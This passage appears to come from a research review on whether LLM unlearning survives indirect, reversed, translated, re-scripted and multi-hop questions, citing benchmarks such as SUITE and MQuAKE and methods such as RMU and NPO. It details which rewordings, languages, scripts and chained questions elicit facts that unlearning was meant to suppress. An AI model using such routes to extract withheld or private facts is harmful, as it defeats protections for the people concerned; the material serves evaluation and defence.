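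Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this directly in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each model was given a new fact, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked a question that combined it with something the model already knew, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The models could repeat the new facts at least 97% of the time, but with ordinary fine-tuning they correctly answered only about 30% of these two-hop questions. They had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same questions when the chain used the original facts.

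To see what was missing, Shi recorded a model's internal state as it read a neutral sentence about the new entity, then inserted that state where the two-hop question referred to "the country" without naming it. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models' scores from 21–28% to about 54%, compared with 51% for the unaltered model on its original facts. So the fine-tuned models could still do the second lookup, but the new fact had not given them a usable bridge. In a related experiment on unaltered models, inserting the bridge helped in the early and middle layers but failed in the late ones, which fits the layer-order account.

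The repair also helps to rule out the possibility that the unaltered models did better because their training text mentioned the person and the real head of state together. The repaired model did just as well, even though no text links the person to the head of state of a country they never belonged to. However, each new fact replaced an old one, so some of the failures could come from the old country, which the model's internal state often still resembled. Balesni and colleagues used invented people, who had no earlier country or spouse to compete with the new one, and chaining was still poor.

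In Shi's experiment, between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer. For example, the model answered "Japan" when asked to name a head of state. If a developer wants to hide the bridge entity, such an answer leaks it, and a tester who only checks whether the final answer is right will miss the leak.

### Facts the model has only ever seen alone

Whether a model can use a fact as a second hop may also depend on how it encountered that fact in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small eight-layer models from scratch on made-up entities and relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The models eventually answered new two-hop questions reliably if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop examples. If they had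 seen the second fact only on its own, they stayed near chance however long they were trained. Whether the first fact had appeared in such examples mattered much less.

Their explanation is that the upper layers never learn to look up the second fact if the model learned it alone. When a model learns a fact alone, the lower layers can find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. On two-hop questions, the models had worked out the bridge by layer 5, which left the upper layers to look up the second fact. The measurements fit this account. On single facts, a linear formula could predict the final layer's state from layer 5 almost perfectly, which suggests that the layers in between did little more than turn the answer into a word. The formula worked much less well on two-hop questions.

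Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the text effectively passed through the same layers twice. The models then succeeded on every type of two-hop question. This design, called a looped transformer, gives a model a second chance to look up a fact, much as written reasoning does. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it, which may partly explain why it chains facts so well, although OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model being more capable in general.

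These models were tiny and trained on artificial data, so their near-total failure may not carry over to a model trained on the web. If the pattern carries over in a milder form, it would protect obscure people more than famous ones. Web text refers to King's marriage in many contexts, while a private person's marriage may appear in only one document, with no other text that draws on it. A two-hop question would then be less likely to elicit the name of the private person's spouse, at least from a model that answers without writing out the steps.

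### What this means for tests with implanted facts

Tests that implant facts and then try to remove them may understate how easily facts from pretraining leak. Facts about the 200 fictional authors created by Maini and colleagues are an example of implanted facts. If a two-hop question about such an author needs two implanted facts, a model that has to answer at once may well fail it even before unlearning, so the question is useless as a test. If only the first fact is implanted, the model has some chance of answering, but a lower one than if it had learned both in pretraining.

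The bias is less clear when the implanted fact comes last in the chain, as King's marriage does in the question about *The Shining*. In Shi's experiments, ordinary fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. A simpler explanation than chaining is that the models had learned to repeat the new answer whenever a question looked similar. Each copy of a model had trained for 40 rounds on the changes for a single test case. Afterwards, the copies correctly answered only 26% to 42% of the questions that the original model had got right about the same relation for other subjects. A test built this way could overstate leaks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' results with small models suggest that a test could understate them.

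The reversal curse affects both implanted and natural facts, and models can chain both kinds when they write out the steps, so the concern is mainly with tests that demand an immediate answer. Changing how facts are implanted could also reduce the problem. Shi added a training objective that makes a phrase such as "her country of citizenship" produce the same internal state as reading the word "Japan". The models then answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions that started from the new fact, which is higher than their score with the original facts. A benchmark that used this method might therefore exaggerate leaks somewhat, but the model would at least have been able to answer its two-hop questions before unlearning.

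## Does unlearning hold when the question is reworded, reversed or translated?

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a benchmark from July 2026, around facts that models already know from pretraining, because tests that implant facts can misjudge how easily this older knowledge leaks. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. In their comparison of unlearning methods, some models seemed to have forgotten the Challenger disaster when asked directly but still named the shuttle in answer to almost every reverse question.

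### How SUITE decides whether a model has forgotten a fact

Peleg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro draft 25 facts for each topic, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has one short answer. The drafting rules exclude facts that a model could guess from two or three options, such as which of the two rocket boosters failed.

One of the facts, for example, is that the Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The direct and indirect questions both ask for the number, but the indirect one identifies the disaster only by its date. The reverse question gives the number and asks for the shuttle's name.

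Each question comes in 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for unlearning and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so a model cannot pass by recognising one writer's style. The testers ask each question both on its own and after a few harmless ones. A fact counts as forgotten only if another AI model judges that none of the answers reveals it.

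This strict rule suits tests of withholding, because someone who wants a fact can keep trying. It also makes SUITE's leak rates not comparable with averages from other benchmarks. Fifteen variants in two formats give a model about 30 chances to leak each fact. If it leaked on only 2% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the fact would still count as known about 45% of the time. The attempts are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the judge also has 30 chances to make a mistake.

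### Models trained on the older kind of data

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested rewording. LKF, which some of the same researchers published in 2025, measures forgetting with paraphrases of the training questions. 18 of its 20 questions about the Challenger disaster name the shuttle. To find out what such a test misses, Peleg and colleagues imitated LKF using SUITE's facts. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to forget the answers to the 25 direct questions in all their wordings. The retain set had 125 questions on five related subjects, including the Columbia disaster and Chernobyl. The training data included no reverse or indirect questions.

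They compared several methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained problem, balancing what the model must forget against what it must keep. JensUn trains the model to give a fixed refusal while keeping its predictions on other questions close to the original model's.

| Method | Leaked to direct questions | Leaked to direct or indirect questions | Leaked to reverse questions |
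|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered model) | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% |

RMU looked better than NPO on direct questions alone. With indirect questions included, RMU leaked almost three times as many facts, and it did no better than the unaltered model on reverse questions. JensUn++, the researchers' own successor to JensUn, leaked only one fact, in response to a reverse question.

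The first column already includes paraphrases, since a leak in any wording counts. Rewording alone therefore elicited little from these models, which were trained on many wordings of each question during unlearning. Removing the name or reversing the question had a much larger effect.

### Has the model lost the fact, or does it react to the name?

RMU's results suggest that the model had learned to react to the word "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues tested this with ten harmless questions containing the word, such as questions about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean or the Dodge Challenger. The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish. When the researchers spelled the word with a lowercase "c", the model gave plausible but often wrong answers.

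This would explain why the model revealed most of the facts it should have withheld once the name was gone. The training data made the name an easy shortcut, because "Challenger" appeared in the questions to forget and never in the ones to keep. The same shortcut caused over-forgetting, in which the model lost access to facts it should have kept. On harmless questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, the unaltered model scored 44% and the RMU model scored zero.

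Li and colleagues' tests of RMU could not have revealed this weakness, because a field such as biology with weapons uses has no single name that the unlearning could be tied to. For the same reason, RMU may withstand rewording better on a broad field than on one event. The Challenger results cover only one event, so they can't show whether it does.

NPO seems to have failed in a different way. Indirect questions elicited only three facts beyond the four that direct questions had elicited. If the NPO model had merely reacted to the shuttle's name, they should have elicited many more. Training had apparently made answers such as "73 seconds" less likely whether or not the question named the shuttle. But it had not made "Challenger", the answer to a reverse question, less likely.

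Research on the reversal curse suggests that models store the two directions of a fact separately, so training against one direction could easily leave the other intact. In line with this, NPO and PDU leaked far less when the researchers added reverse questions to the training data, although RMU still failed. The NPO model also gave unrequested information about the disaster when answering two of the ten harmless questions.

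### What does a reverse answer give away?

Someone who asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds already has the detail and learns only the name. This leak is fairly harmless for a historical event, but when the question is about a private person, the name may be the sensitive part. Asking which patient had a certain rare diagnosis can reveal who the patient is, even if the model refuses to discuss that patient's health when asked by name.

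The answers to reverse questions are also easier to guess than they seem. All 25 questions in a set point to the same topic, and the United States lost only two space shuttles in flight, so a model that knows the Challenger was destroyed can probably name it without knowing how many seconds into the flight it broke apart. The unaltered models' results fit this explanation. Across the four topics, Llama 3.2 3B revealed 71% of the facts when asked direct questions and 91% when asked reverse ones, while Qwen3.5 9B revealed 58% and 82%. In experiments on the reversal curse, by contrast, reverse questions were usually harder.

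The 100% for RMU shows that the model still connected the name with the disaster, which is enough to fail a test of whether it had forgotten the topic. It does not prove that 25 separate details survived. The indirect questions are better evidence about the details, because the model has to supply the number or name that the developer wanted to hide.

### How precise are results from 25 facts?

With 25 facts per topic, each fact is worth four percentage points, so RMU's 4% on direct questions is one leaked fact and JensUn's 12% on reverse questions is three. If the 25 were a random sample of all facts about the disaster, the 95% interval for the true leak rate would be about 3% to 31% after three leaks. With no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The table therefore cannot show whether JensUn or gradient difference is better on reverse questions, where they differ by one fact.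 RMU's jump from one leaked fact to 20 is far too large to be chance.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for reverse questions, because a model that writes "Challenger" for one will tend to get many of them right. That may be why the methods in the table leaked either nearly everything or very little on these questions.

The leak rates also depend on how strongly the researchers applied each method. Raising NPO's learning rate, which makes larger changes to the weights at each step, cut direct leaks from 16% to 4%. But the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 57% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. The leak rates Peleg and colleagues report come from settings that kept the models usable.

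### Do some wordings get around unlearning?

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, looked at which kinds of paraphrase leave a fact most accessible after unlearning. They used SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, to have models unlearn the answers to questions about the fictional authors created by Maini and colleagues. They then compared pairs of wordings of the same question to see which made the right answer more probable.

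After unlearning, wordings with a different modal verb, such as "can" or "could", did better in 68% of comparisons, down from 78% before. The models seem to handle these wordings well in general, and unlearning reduced that advantage. Wordings that move part of the question into a subordinate clause gained slightly, from 55% to 59%. These effects are small, and the modal-verb result is based on only 28 questions.

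The wording can still matter for a single fact. In one example, the model had to name an author from a birthplace and date of birth. After unlearning, the right answer had a probability of 0.83 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.62 when it was an ordinary question with the details in a different order. Both probabilities are high enough that the fact would probably leak.

### Translation into another language

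Translation changes almost every word of a question but not its meaning. In a final test, Peleg and colleagues disguised their direct questions in ten ways, including French and Spanish translation, scrambled word order and role-play. Together, the disguises raised the overall leak rate of unlearned models by at most five percentage points. However, these models had trained on SUITE's broader data, not on the older kind. The name "Challenger" is also spelled the same way in French and Spanish, so a model that had learned to react to it would still do so.

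Skow and colleagues ran a much larger test, covering 174 combinations of language and script. They trained three small models on the fictional authors in one language at a time, and had each model unlearn them in that language until at least 95% of the effect was gone. Then they asked the models about the authors in the other languages.

They measured removal with a formula. If p is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer, the share of access left is

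(p after unlearning − p without the facts) / (p before unlearning − p without the facts)

where "without the facts" refers to a model that never saw them. The share removed is one minus this figure.

| Method | Removed in the original language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
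| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

A figure above 100% means that the right answer became less probable than in a model that had never seen the fact.

On average, most of the forgetting carried over to other languages, but the amount varied widely between them. Only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal with RMU, and 30% did with SimNPO. The language with the least removal was sometimes a widely spoken one, such as Russian, which ranked last for 27 of 70 models that had unlearned with RMU. Someone trying to elicit a fact can try several languages, so the worst case matters more than the average.

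However, there was often little to remove when both the question and the answer were in a new language. Learning the facts in one language had raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.47 when only the question was in another language, but by only 0.09 when the answer was too. Even if unlearning leaves a large share of that 0.09 increase in place, the chance of a leak may still be small.

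The gap between 0.47 and 0.09 suggests that models often understand a question in a foreign language but struggle to write the answer in that language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports more direct evidence. Performance improved considerably when the model was asked a question in one language but told to answer in the language it had learned the facts in. Language pairs with larger improvements also tended to share more of the unlearning effect (a correlation of 0.50). A thorough leak test should therefore vary the question and answer languages separately, because a model that fails to answer a Hindi question in Hindi might still answer it in English.

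### Facts learned in several languages

Forgetting carries over to other languages much less well when a model has learned the same fact in several languages. In another experiment, Skow and colleagues trained nine models on the fictional authors in six languages each. When they had each model unlearn in only one language, English worked best for eight of the nine, but those eight still kept between 64% and 77% of their access to the facts in the other five languages.

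The researchers also had the models write out answers in all six languages and used an AI judge to count those that revealed the whole withheld fact.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers revealing the whole fact | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
| Best three of six | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

Unlearning in every language removed the most information, but the models still leaked the whole fact in about one answer in seven and produced far more gibberish. These leak rates may be slightly too low, because in a check on 192 facts, the judge found whole-fact leaks about four percentage points less often than a human reader did.

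The difference between the two experiments matters for real requests. The web covers Stephen King's life in many languages, so a model has probably learned about his marriage in several of them, and unlearning this in English may leave it retrievable in most of the others. A private person who appears in a few documents in one language is closer to the first experiment, where forgetting carried over better. This comparison is only suggestive, because all the facts in the experiments were implanted by fine-tuning.

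### The same language in different letters

Some of the clearest failures come from changing the script. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested facts about the fictional authors in five languages, writing Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and Latin letters. They used their own method, UNLEARN, which finds the part of the weights that a set of facts depends on and subtracts it. It was the only one of seven methods to pass their test even in English.

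Their test, which comes from Maini and colleagues, takes the scores that show how a model rates true answers against false ones. It then checks whether the scores of the unlearned model and of one that never saw the facts could plausibly come from the same distribution. The result is a p-value, and anything above 0.1 counts as a pass. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with passes in bold:

| Unlearned in | Tested in English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi in Latin letters | Hindi in its own script |
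|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.257** | **0.197** | **0.249** | **0.174** | 0.040 |
| Italian | **0.216** | **0.195** | **0.284** | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.090 | **0.154** |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every form written in Latin letters and failed only in Hindi script. Aya 23, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern in Chinese, with 0.153 in Latin letters and 0.046 in Chinese characters. Unlearning also transferred better from English to Hindi, where it nearly worked, than from Hindi to English, where it clearly failed.

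These figures are p-values from a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, so 0.04 does not mean that 4% of the facts leaked. A pass means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models. Before unlearning, the p-value for Hindi script was below 0.0000000000000001. Unlearning in English raised it to just short of the pass mark, so the model's Hindi answers had changed a great deal. Lizzo and Heck call this a failure, which is correct by their rule, but it is much weaker evidence of a leak than a model writing out the withheld fact.

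Bad translation is probably not the main cause, since bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the sampled questions in every language. Lizzo and Heck also separated the part of the weights that the languages share from the parts specific to each language. Removing the shared part made the model forget across languages, while removing a language-specific part mostly affected that language. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), describes the underlying idea that unlearning a fact in one language can leave traces in another if the weights that hold it in the two languages only partly overlap.

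Skow and colleagues isolated the effect of script by having models unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, then asking the same questions in Hindi script. The answers were in Hindi script throughout. For a question about which genre the fictional author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in, unlearning reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.54 to less than 0.001 in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 in Hindi script. Across 16 runs with two methods, suppression was also much stronger when the test questions were in the same script as the questions used for unlearning.

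This resembles the effect of the capital letter in "Challenger" on the model trained with RMU. In both cases, the model had learned to suppress an answer after a certain string of characters, but another spelling of the same words still elicited the fact. Unlearning facts about a person whose name is written in one script therefore may not stop the model from revealing them when the name is written in another.

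### When forgetting spreads too far

Findings differ on how far forgetting spreads between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly stays in the language it was applied in, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese reduced access to the facts to nearly zero in every language tested. Gradient ascent in Arabic left an average score of 0.221 in the other languages.

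Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods, since a model that gradient ascent has ruined cannot reveal withheld facts in any language. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* itself attributes much of the strong forgetting to broad damage. In one experiment, a model was meant to forget facts in one language but keep them in the others. After unlearning in Arabic with NPO, its score on facts it should have kept was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages.

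Unlearning in Arabic would have appeared to transfer extremely well to the other languages if a tester had asked only about the withheld facts. Testers also need to ask harmless questions in each language to tell whether the model has forgotten those facts or its general abilities have been damaged.

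## Do multi-hop questions recover unlearned facts?

A model that no longer answers "Who wrote *The Shining*?" may still answer "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" The second question identifies the book by its protagonist, avoiding the title that unlearning may have trained the model to react to. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, models unlearned with RMU leaked far more in response to indirect questions than to direct ones. Of three other studies that compared chained questions with direct ones, two found that chained questions generally leak more, and one found no consistent difference.

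The three studies use different measures, but each also tested the original model. Dividing a model's score after unlearning by its score before gives the share of its answers that it kept, which makes the results easier to compare.

| Study | What the model unlearned | Direct answers that survived | Multi-hop answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | One link in each chain | 67% | 92% |
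| Shah and colleagues | Facts about a person | 20% | 28% at two hops, 40% at three |
| Qian and colleagues | Single facts | 56% | 57% for chains |

The first row is for one method on one model. The second averages 12 methods on one model, and the third averages six methods on three models.

### Unlearning one link in a chain

Choi and colleagues ran the earliest of the three studies, in 2024. They adapted MQuAKE, whose questions chain two to four facts from Wikidata. In their main experiment, they made Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini each unlearn 523 single facts, then tested both models on multi-hop questions that usually depended on one of those facts.

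The main measure, probing accuracy, counts a fact as known if the right answer is the model's top prediction. These are the results for Llama with NPO and further training on the retain set:

| | Direct, to forget | Direct, to keep | Multi-hop, to forget | Multi-hop, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| After unlearning | 66.8% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 95.4% |

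The columns for facts to keep show how much of each drop is general damage. The score for withheld facts fell 28 points more than the score for facts to keep on direct questions, but only 5 points more on multi-hop questions.

Doubling the forget set cut the multi-hop score to 79.6%, but the score on multi-hop questions that the model should still have answered also fell, to 84.1%, so most of the extra forgetting was not specific to the targeted facts. Without training on the retain set, all three methods in the study ruined both models.

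Probing accuracy probably overstates the leak a user would see. The unaltered Llama had a probing accuracy of 98.1% on multi-hop questions, but its written answers contained on average only 29.2% of the words in the right answer. NPO had little effect on this second score, even for direct questions, where it fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. For multi-hop questions, it fell from 29.2% to 29.1%.

Phi forgot more, and its written answers show no sign that multi-hop questions recovered more unlearned facts than direct ones. Its score fell by about half on both, from 80.4% to 39.3% on direct questions and from 52.6% to 26.9% on multi-hop ones. However, its score on multi-hop questions it should have kept also fell, from 53.8% to 31.9%, so most of the multi-hop forgetting was collateral damage. Phi's probing accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.5% on the multi-hop questions it should have failed. Choi and colleagues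 suggest that the retain training taught Phi things it had not learned well before.

### Questions built from what the model knows

Shah and colleagues had models unlearn a person rather than a single link. They generated questions from the map of facts they had extracted from the original model. In most of their examples, the answer is the person's name. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with targets from RWKU, a benchmark of 200 famous people.

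| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average accuracy after unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Average share that survived | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| Share that survived the most thorough method | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| Share that survived the least thorough method | 29% | 46% | 64% |

The raw scores understate the increase, because the original model also did worse on three-hop questions. The most thorough method, unlearning via logit difference, trains a helper model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from those of the main model. The least thorough, task vectors, trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

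All 12 methods leaked more with each extra hop. The same was true on two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B. On the fictional authors from Maini and colleagues, the averages were almost the same, at 20.6% for one hop, 26.8% for two and 33.7% for three. However, two versions of DPO leaked slightly less there at three hops than at two.

The unlearned models leaked slightly more information when Shah and colleagues replaced the names of intermediate entities in two-hop questions with aliases. Average accuracy rose by 2.4 points, to 29.4%. The original model's accuracy barely changed, so the aliases had not simply made the questions easier. Prompting the models to solve the two-hop questions step by step made almost no difference; average accuracy was 26.9%.

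### How far can those results be trusted?

The trend is regular, but the main results cover at most six people. Each figure is an average of three runs, and each run unlearned 1% of the targets, which is two people in RWKU.

Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each kind. If that is the total, the 95% interval around a single score is eight or nine points either way, more than the seven-point difference between one and two hops. The agreement between the 12 methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were probably all tested on the same questions.

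Questions with different numbers of hops also ask about different facts. One of the published three-hop examples asks who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The answer is Tabitha King, whereas the answer to the shorter examples is Stephen King. Training that makes "Stephen King" improbable may do less to suppress "Tabitha King". If many of the three-hop questions change the answer in this way, some of the increase comes from that change rather than the extra hop.

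The method calls for testing only questions that the original model answered correctly, so that model should score 100% at every depth. It scored only 84.1% at three hops, which suggests that the filter did not work as described. Dividing by the original model's score corrects for this only roughly.

A further test used the Harry Potter books. A model unlearned with gradient ascent scored zero on an older benchmark for knowledge of the books, which suggests complete removal. Questions from Shah and colleagues still elicited 9.2% of the answers at one hop, 20.5% at two and 26.4% at three. However, on the knowledge it was meant to keep, the model also scored zero on the older benchmark but 66% or more on the new questions. It is hard to see how both results could be right, so this comparison is weak evidence that the model retained unlearned facts the older benchmark missed.

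### Six logical forms

Chains are only one way to combine facts. Qian and colleagues tested five others as well, with 500 questions of each form built from MQuAKE. Their measure, forget quality, is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

A score of 100% means the model lost every answer, and 0% means it lost none. A negative score means it answered more questions correctly after unlearning. The averages below combine results for six methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

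| Question form | What the model has to do | Average forget quality | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact | 44% | 6% to 80% |
| Conjunction | Find what two entities share | 53% | 11% to 88% |
| Alias | Apply a fact to the same entity under another name | 47% | 18% to 82% |
| Chain | Follow one fact to the next | 43% | −16% to 83% |
| Elimination | Rule out one option and give the other | 39% | 5% to 81% |
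| General rule | Apply a rule to a particular case | 36% | −55% to 77% |
| Failed consequence | Reason back from something that did not happen | 34% | −44% to 89% |

On average, unlearning worked about as well on chains as on direct questions, and it worked better on chains in eight of the 18 combinations of method and model. With gradient ascent on Llama, for example, forget quality was 82.8% for chains and 72.0% for direct questions. Forget quality was also slightly higher for aliases than for direct questions, unlike in the results from Shah and colleagues.

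Many of these models had barely unlearned anything, though. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-32B removed only 17.6% of direct answers, so anyone who wanted a fact could simply have asked for it. A multi-hop question can only recover a fact if the direct question fails, and just three of the 18 combinations removed more than 70% of direct answers. One is gradient ascent on Llama, where chains leaked less. In the other two, chains leaked more:

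- With NPO on Llama, 39% of chained answers survived, compared with 28% of direct ones.
- With PALU on Qwen3-14B, the figures were 33% and 20%. PALU is a recent method that changes only the model's most likely words at the start of a sensitive answer.

So the results contradict the earlier studies less than the averages suggest, although three cases are too few to be sure.

Some other question forms leaked far more than chained questions. With task vectors on Llama, forget quality was 63.5% for chained questions but only 27.6% for failed consequences. For gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, elimination was among the hardest forms to forget on every model. Qian and colleagues conclude that tests limited to direct and chained questions can make unlearning look much better than it is.

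This conclusion depends on whether the other question forms test stored knowledge, and some of the questions do not seem to. One, from a companion set about Harry Potter, asks what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and "Entity X" will not. A reader can work out that X is not one of his students without having heard of Dumbledore. An elimination question has the same weakness if it names both options and then rules one out. A model that has truly forgotten the facts would still get such questions right.

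The negative scores support the same conclusion. On Llama, a method that shifts the model's attention away from sensitive words scored −55% for general rules and −44% for failed consequences. Unlearning cannot add knowledge of the withheld fact, so something else must explain these scores, such as a change in how the model handles that type of question.

### Is the final answer something the model unlearned?

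The answer to a multi-hop question is often a word that the unlearning never targeted, as in the question about where Tesla's chief executive was born. Every chain in the study by Choi and colleagues had at least two links, and usually only one was unlearned. If that link was equally likely to be anywhere in the chain, it was the last one at most half the time.

In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent with retain training to make a small model unlearn Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship. When asked which currency people use in the country where she is a citizen, the model gave "United States dollar" a probability of 0.576 both before and after unlearning.

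They also found that unlearning tends to suppress an answer wherever it appears. When the same method made a model unlearn that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, the probability of "Los Angeles" as the birthplace of the singer Jamie Grace fell from 0.56 to 0.26. NPO cut accuracy from 79.6% to 52.8% on a larger set of questions that had the same answer as an unlearned fact but were about someone else.

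If unlearning only suppressed the withheld answer, a model should fail multi-hop questions that end in that answer. The benchmark from Dahal and colleagues can test this because its two- and three-hop questions are of this kind. The unlearning used only direct questions. The shares below come from the researchers' scores, which measure how many of the right answer's words the model wrote.

| Method and model | Direct answers that survived | Multi-hop answers that survived |
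|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama-3-8B | 39% | 67% |
| NPO, Mistral-7B | 1% | 0.5% |
| Gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B | 83% | 95% |
| Gradient ascent, Mistral-7B | 2% | 53% |

The study covers seven existing methods on these two models, and a larger share of multi-hop answers survived in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was NPO on Mistral, which removed nearly everything. So multi-hop questions can recover more information even when the answer is the exact word the developer tried to suppress.

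Gradient ascent on Mistral is the most striking case. Direct questions alone would have revealed almost no leak, yet more than half of the multi-hop score remained. The model still worked, since its score on unrelated facts had risen. The size of the gap is uncertain because Mistral was poor at these multi-hop questions even before unlearning, when its answers contained only 42% of the right words.

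### Lucky guesses

The answers to some multi-hop questions are easy to guess. Choi and colleagues asked which continent contains the country linked to the rugby club Castres Olympique. The unaltered model named the United Kingdom instead of the expected France, but still correctly answered "Europe". A model could therefore lose the withheld fact completely after unlearning and still get such a question right. Similarly, a model that knows only that DeGeneres is famous in America can guess the dollar when asked the currency question about her.

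Guessing should inflate the surviving share most when a question has few likely answers, and least when it asks for a person's name. So the results from Shah and colleagues are more convincing than those based on Wikidata chains, because few people would guess "Stephen King" without some link between him and the question. But a famous name is still easier to guess than an obscure one, especially if the question makes clear that the answer is a novelist.

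Testing a model that never saw the withheld facts would show how many answers are guesses, but retraining one usually takes too much compute. Removing part of the question is a check that takes less. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied unaltered models with two-hop questions such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They dropped a question if the model also gave the right answer to "the spouse of the performer" or "the spouse of Imagine". The first version detects guesses of popular names, and the second detects a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono.

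### Damage can hide a leak

Aggressive unlearning lowers multi-hop scores by removing facts the model was supposed to keep. For example, a question that leads from Jack Torrance to Stephen King depends on the fact that Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*. If unlearning removes that fact, the model can't connect Torrance to King, and information about King appears to have been removed more thoroughly than it was.

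This kind of damage was common. In Shah and colleagues' tests, accuracy on facts one step away from the withheld ones fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%, and to 44.6% with plain gradient ascent. Accuracy on facts two steps away was somewhat higher, averaging 67.7%. Broken links may also explain why gradient ascent on Llama seemed to remove chains better than direct answers in Qian and colleagues' study.

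General reasoning can also suffer. Qian and colleagues report that PALU halved Llama's score on a set of reasoning tasks. They report a forget quality of 93% for PALU in the same experiment, but that figure does not match their detailed results, which range from −26% to 81% depending on the form of question.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure both leaks of withheld facts and damage to other knowledge with one score. They averaged the percentage of multi-hop questions about withheld facts that the model got wrong with the percentage about other facts that it got right. A perfect model would score 100. A model that answers every question correctly scores 50, and so does one that answers none, because each does perfectly on one half and fails the other. Guessing at random also gives 50.

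Existing unlearning methods were tested on three small models, and each run was stopped once accuracy on the direct questions had fallen to chance. Multi-hop scores then ranged from 47.0 to 55.5, compared with 48 to 51 for the unaltered models, so the unlearning had barely carried over to multi-hop questions. NPO scored 49.5 on Gemma-2 2B but also cut the model's accuracy on unrelated facts from 86.0% to 60.8%. At least part of the problem there was general damage to the model, so these scores do not show that every model leaked.

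Developers can't determine from a combined score whether to make the unlearning stronger or weaker. Testers need separate scores for the withheld facts and the facts the model should retain. They should also ask about each retained link in a chain on its own, because a failed multi-hop question is evidence of forgetting only if the model can still answer correctly about the other links.

### Does unlearning miss the later layers?

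A model that answers a multi-hop question by following the chain of facts must use the withheld one, so it should fail at least as often as when asked for that fact directly. If it scores higher on multi-hop questions than on direct ones, and guessing does not explain the difference, it must be reaching the answer some other way.

Shah and colleagues propose that the fact is available in more than one part of the network. In their account, a model asked who wrote *The Shining* retrieves the answer in its middle layers, so unlearning mainly disrupts those layers. When asked who wrote the book with Jack Torrance, the model first identifies the book in its early layers, then retrieves the author in later layers that unlearning has left largely intact.

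To look for this pattern, they identified which entity the model's internal state represented at each layer, much as Liu and colleagues did. For the direct question, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, *The Shining* appeared somewhere in layers 1 to 11 and "Stephen King" in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model could almost never resolve the direct question, but it still resolved the two-hop question in the same two stages.

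Biran and colleagues had developed this approach on unaltered models, using hundreds of questions per model. Their results support the general sequence, since the bridge entity tended to appear first and the final answer in later layers. They detected the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly.

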